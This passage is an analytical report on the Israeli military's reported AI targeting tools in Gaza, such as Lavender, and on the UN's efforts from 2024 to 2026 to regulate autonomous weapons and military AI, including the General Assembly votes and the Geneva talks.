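The Council also appoints special rapporteurs, unpaid experts who investigate particular subjects or countries and do not speak for Guterres or the UN. Ben Saul, the rapporteur on counterterrorism, responded almost at once. According to The Business Standard's *Israel accused of ‘AI-assisted genocide’ in Gaza* (2024), he focused on the claim that the IDF would accept 15 or 20 deaths for each junior militant. The headline's phrase "AI-assisted genocide" came from Marc Owen Jones, an academic in Qatar, who also called for a moratorium on the use of AI in the war, a proposal close to a literal reading of Guterres's "no part".

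Five other rapporteurs issued a joint statement on 15 April (UN News, *News in Brief 15 April 2024*, 2024). They included Francesca Albanese, who covers the Palestinian territories, and Balakrishnan Rajagopal, who covers housing. Unlike Guterres, they named the Gospel, Where's Daddy? and Lavender systems. They said in the United Nations release that, "if proven true", the use of these systems, combined with less human care to avoid civilian harm, would help explain the number of deaths and destroyed homes. They were especially concerned about unguided bombs dropped on family homes at night.

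The experts applied the condition only to the claims about AI. They said unconditionally that the systematic destruction of homes and services was a crime against humanity, so their main accusation did not depend on the Lavender report being correct.

To support the link to AI, the experts said that more than 15,000 deaths, "almost half of all civilian deaths so far", occurred in the first six weeks, when the IDF seemed to have relied heavily on AI. This is weak evidence, because +972 reported that the IDF was also applying looser limits on civilian deaths in those weeks, and deaths would probably have risen sharply with or without Lavender. The experts also seem to have counted all of the dead as civilians. 15,000 is about 45 percent of the release's total of just over 33,000 people killed, but Gaza's health ministry does not separate civilians from fighters.

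### The Vienna conference

Austria had invited governments to a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna on 29 and 30 April. Klare (2024), in *Strong Support at Conference for ‘Killer Robot’ Regulation*, reports that officials from 144 countries came. The Austrian foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, called it "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation", after the physicist who helped build the atomic bomb and later argued for controls on nuclear arms.

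Speakers did bring up Gaza. Eivind Vad Petersson, Norway's state secretary for foreign affairs, said that breaking the law of war when using autonomous weapons makes military operations less effective, "as I'm sorry to say we have seen play out in Gaza". Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* quotes the remark without explaining it. He was probably talking about breaches of the law in general, because the published accounts of Israel's tools describe decision support rather than autonomous weapons. Minor was more careful, presenting Gaza as an example of military AI "more broadly", but she then argued that it made a treaty on autonomous weapons more urgent. That does not quite follow, since such a treaty might not cover Lavender.

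Mirjana Spoljaric, the Red Cross president who had made the joint appeal with Guterres, did not name Gaza. In *Statement by ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric* (2024), she said that allegations of autonomous weapons in current wars were "difficult to verify definitively". Like Guterres, she objected to leaving life-and-death decisions to software. Her legal argument was that someone who does not know what an autonomous weapon will hit, or where or when, cannot judge whether the civilian harm will be excessive. The officers in Gaza, by contrast, chose the house and roughly the time. They may not have known who was inside, but a ban on unpredictable weapons would not have changed that.

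Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian official who organised the conference, told Tirone that classical arms control does not work here because AI in war is "a combination of dual-use technologies" rather than a single weapon. Governments might have to manage for now with export controls and the existing law of war. His point applies especially to targeting software, much of which consists of databases and pattern recognition that civilians also use.

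*Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024), compiled by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, lists Palestine, the United States, Russia and China among the speakers, but not Israel. In his closing summary, Schallenberg found "strong convergence" on banning autonomous weapons that cannot comply with international law or are ethically unacceptable, and on regulating the rest. Neither category clearly includes a program like Lavender, which sends names to an analyst.

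Even on autonomous weapons, governments disagreed about where to negotiate. Klare writes that most wanted a binding treaty, preferably through the General Assembly, where no single country can block one. The United States, Britain, Japan, Australia, Canada, Italy and Turkey preferred to continue the Geneva talks, where the United States and Russia had already used the consensus rule to hold up binding limits.

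## Later evidence and the UN's attempts to set rules, mid-2024 to December 2026

In May 2024, Human Rights Watch found what looked like Israeli military planning data in the source code of a public website. The IDF had built the site to give people in Gaza evacuation instructions and had apparently published the data by mistake. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and listed each block's population, civilian movements, Israeli troop presence, running count of attacks, and the surnames of its largest extended families.

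The website's data is useful evidence because it came from neither Abraham's six officers nor the IDF's spokesmen. The site held the population and evacuation figures needed for the casualty estimates the officers had described, at least for whole blocks. Human Rights Watch thinks the IDF used such data to track the evacuation and predict civilian harm, though it could not confirm this. The troop positions on the site matched those of mid-November 2023.

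The population figures matched a census about ten years old. If a population grows by 2 percent a year, a ten-year-old count misses about 18 percent of the current population, so estimates of civilian deaths would be too low unless the IDF corrected for growth. The movement figures could also mislead. In October 2023, officers had shown journalists a system that tracked more than a million mobile phones by the towers they connected to. Towers give only a rough position, and because Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity, many phones were probably dead, so an officer could easily mistake an occupied block for an empty one.

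### Human Rights Watch's assessment

In September 2024, Human Rights Watch published its guide to this monitoring system, the Gospel, Where's Daddy? and Lavender. It had less evidence of its own about the last three and relied on officials' public statements, media reports, and interviews with experts and journalists, so its account of how officers used Lavender mostly repeats what Abraham had reported. The guide's main addition was an explanation of how a program like Lavender learns from a list of suspected militants. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the IDF uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does. It could not document when or where the IDF used any of the tools, and it offered no new figures for error rates, review times or collateral damage limits.

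The law of war requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian. The group argues that Lavender tends to reverse that presumption by scoring a whole population for suspicion. If officers acted on the scores without enough scrutiny and killed civilians as a result, they would have broken the law of war and might have committed war crimes. This conclusion remains conditional because the group had no independent evidence of how closely officers checked the scores.

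Human Rights Watch also worries about the word "terrorist", which the law of war does not define. Israel has applied it to Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank. A program trained on equally broad labels would learn to mark civilians. The group does not know what labels the IDF used, but its concern fits what one of the officers Abraham interviewed complained about, that the training data included civil defence workers.

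The guide goes too far in calling the output of these programs impossible to check. Analysts may have no way to see why a program gave a man a high score, but they can still look for other evidence that he is a fighter. According to Abraham, intelligence staff did this for several hundred names before the IDF stopped requiring it for the rest.

### More soldiers, and some documents

Sophia Goodfriend interviewed Israeli intelligence veterans in the summer of 2024 and wrote about them in the London Review of Books that September. Some had served after 7 October, and others had left the military years earlier. Her sources confirmed that the IDF had used Lavender, the Gospel and Where's Daddy? widely in Gaza. She changed their names, so readers cannot rule out that one of them had also talked to Abraham, but their stories contain much that his article does not.

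A reservist she calls David volunteered for a surveillance unit that had not chosen targets before the war but began doing so almost at once. People the unit had been watching, many of whom had no part in Hamas's military operations, became possible targets. His commander wanted some success to show the military leadership. "They lowered their standards," David said. His account supports the claim that pressure for targets weakened human review and suggests that the pressure was not confined to units using Lavender.

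David also said that mobile networks were down and that people in Hamas's military wing had thrown away their phones. That would have been a serious problem for any program that finds militants through their phones, because the phones still in use would have belonged disproportionately to civilians, including some who had taken over a militant's old one.

Another veteran, Alon, had worked on the West Bank in the late 2010s with tools that ranked civilians, many of them minors, by how likely they were to carry out a "lone wolf" attack. His account concerns a different place and an earlier period, but it makes the IDF's denial that it has AI for predicting who is a terrorist harder to believe. Alon returned to his old base two days after the Hamas attack and concluded within a week that commanders wanted to bomb hundreds of targets a day and were content to "let the machines do it".

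Goodfriend's article is weaker support for the 20-second check. She attributes that figure to whistleblowers who had spoken to other reporters, and none of the people she quotes timed a review, so her article doesn't count as a second source for it.

The strongest later evidence on collateral damage limits came from The New York Times in December 2024. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reviewed dozens of military records, and found that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk killing up to 20 civilians in each strike. A., the target-room officer, remembered the same limit and said that no special permission was needed. Some of the newspaper's interviewees may also have been Abraham's sources, but the records provide evidence beyond their accounts. The order does not settle whether officers also weighed each strike individually, as the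 IDF insists they did.

In February 2025, the Associated Press reported an Israeli intelligence officer's account of a spreadsheet with the Arabic word for "finals" in its title, which had ended up as evidence in several people's files. When he checked it, he found that it was a list of about 1,000 students taking exams. The case does not involve Lavender by name. It suggests that some officers reviewed the evidence properly, and it illustrates the kind of mistake that someone checking only for a male voice would have missed.

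In August 2025, +972, Local Call and The Guardian reported on a classified Israeli database of more than 47,000 people whom military intelligence considered active in Hamas or Islamic Jihad. By May 2025 it listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. Named fighters therefore made up about 17 percent of the dead. The IDF disputed the figures, and the true share of fighters may be higher, since some would have died without being identified. The 17 percent figure cannot be converted into an error rate for Lavender, because a strike on a correctly identified militant could also kill his family.

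### Guterres returns to autonomous weapons

Guterres raised targeting software again in December 2024, when he told the Security Council that algorithms had reportedly already played a part in life-and-death decisions, including the selection of targets. When he returned to the Council in September 2025, he instead demanded human control over the use of force and a ban on autonomous weapons that operate without it.

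On 25 August 2026, Guterres and Mirjana Spoljaric, the Red Cross president, renewed their appeal of three years earlier. In the text published by the ICRC, they warned that the world was close to a "moral red line", which they defined as "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their demand that negotiations on a binding agreement "must begin now". They wanted some weapons prohibited and others restricted, but PBS's *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* notes that they did not ask for a blanket ban.

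The appeal was about machines that attack people without human involvement, a much narrower concern than Guterres's demand in April 2024 that "no part" of such a decision go to an algorithm. "Targeting" could include putting a man's name on a list, as Lavender reportedly did, but Guterres and Spoljaric can hardly have had Lavender in mind. They said the line was close, not that anyone had crossed it, and Guterres had criticised Lavender, at least indirectly, more than two years before. PBS adds that their organisations had not confirmed any use of autonomous weapons in battle.

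In November 2026, Guterres kept to the narrower subject of autonomous weapons in a video message to governments meeting in Geneva. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) quotes him urging them to prevent the use and spread of "these merciless weapons". His choice is defensible, because governments had discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade and were close to being able to negotiate, and adding targeting databases to the agenda would have given opponents another reason to delay. But his main campaign no longer addressed the AI targeting that had troubled him in Gaza.

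### Two sets of resolutions

The General Assembly dealt with autonomous weapons and military AI separately. Its resolutions on these subjects do not bind anyone.

Israel abstained in 2023 when the Assembly's disarmament committee first voted on a resolution on autonomous weapons, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. The United States did not abstain or vote against it. The full Assembly adopted the resolution that December. The report that the resolution requested from Guterres came out in the summer of 2024 and repeated his call for a treaty by 2026.

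A second resolution followed on 2 December 2024. United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* names only Belarus, North Korea and Russia as voting against it. The resolution led to talks in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) calls them the first such talks to include all states. This mattered because the Geneva talks take place under a convention with only 128 members.

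At the next vote, on 1 December 2025, Israel and the United States both moved into opposition. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records that they voted against all three of that day's resolutions on AI and weapons.

| Date | Subject | For | Against | Abstained | Israel and the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2024 | Autonomous weapons | 166 | 3 | 15 | Neither voted against |
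| 1 December 2025 | Autonomous weapons | 164 | 6 | 7 | Both against |
| 1 December 2025 | Military AI in general | 167 | 5 | 5 | Both against |
| 1 December 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | 118 | 9 | 44 | Both against |

The large majorities supported fairly modest texts. The 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons asked governments in Geneva to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations". It encouraged "further exchanges" but did not schedule another round of talks in New York. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots regretted this retreat in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).

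The resolution on military AI is more relevant to Lavender because it covers more than weapons that act alone. The Assembly had adopted its first resolution on the subject in December 2024 and asked Guterres for a report. The 2025 resolution set up informal exchanges in Geneva about his conclusions, including proposals for new norms. Governments could now use these exchanges to discuss target lists and 20-second checks, but they had not agreed to write any rules.

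### The night of 20 November

In early September 2026, the expert group at the Geneva talks agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called the text a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the group's report as heavily watered down. His publisher, Lex International, campaigns for a treaty, so he had reason to be disappointed, but his account of the November conference is unusually detailed and agrees with the news agencies on the outcome.

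The conference opened on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda the same day in a dispute over the European Union's speaking rights. The delegates spent the week meeting informally. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating binding rules. According to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, around 100 countries wanted such rules, and the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed.

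By Thursday evening, according to Løvold, the main parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark words that governments have not accepted. On Friday someone suggested a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to explain. Supporters of a treaty then gave up more and more of the text. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, governments would still "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to the prohibitions and restrictions. An hour and a half later, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "including prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

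Governments agreed to elaborate this instrument in 2027 and 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass was either half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The optimistic view is that governments now have a deadline and some kind of document to work on. A diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "at least … remains a possibility". But any member can still veto the result, and the countries that resisted the word "negotiate" seem unlikely to accept a binding text in two years.

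Governments missed the 2026 target. The original goal was to finish negotiations by then, as UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* reported, although ABC News describes it as a deadline for launching them. Negotiations had not formally begun when the conference ended, and Guterres was due to leave office at the end of the year.

The treaty's supporters could negotiate elsewhere. Tariq Rauf, a former International Atomic Energy Agency official, told Deen that this would depend on progress in 2027 and 2028 and on whether the majority was willing to act. The model is the Oslo Process, in which willing governments wrote the 2008 ban on cluster munitions outside the UN. They avoided a veto, but Israel, the United States and Russia never joined the resulting treaty.

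### Whether a treaty would cover Lavender

A binding agreement would probably not cover Lavender if it used definitions like those common in the talks. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist*, the weapons under discussion can identify, select and engage targets "without requiring separate human authorization for each attack". Lavender does not engage targets, and both the IDF and the officers say a human approves each strike.

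To apply a treaty on autonomous weapons to Israel's tools, a lawyer would first have to show that a database, an officer and an aircraft with an ordinary bomb together make up one autonomous weapon. Human Rights Watch does not make that argument. The lawyer could then try to argue that a 20-second approval by someone who checks only that the target is a man is not real authorisation. This would be a sensible reading of a rule that required "meaningful human control", a phrase many governments and campaigners favour.

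A narrow treaty could even encourage armies to build more systems like Lavender. An army could avoid a ban on autonomous weapons by having an officer approve each attack, and if the treaty did not specify what the officer had to know or how long he had to spend, a hurried approval would be enough.

Governments could write a rule for software that advises people. The resolution on nuclear command systems came fairly close, demanding that humans keep control and oversight of those systems "including those that integrate artificial intelligence technology". A similar rule for conventional strikes might require an analyst to confirm each target from evidence other than the program's score, and to record having done so. Nicole van Rooijen, director of Stop Killer Robots, mentioned "AI in the targeting cycle" when she criticised the Geneva outcome, so at least some campaigners want the discussion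 to cover this kind of software. The instrument planned for 2028 has no agreed content yet, so governments could in principle still include such a rule, but in November they could not agree even to keep the words "prohibitions and restrictions".
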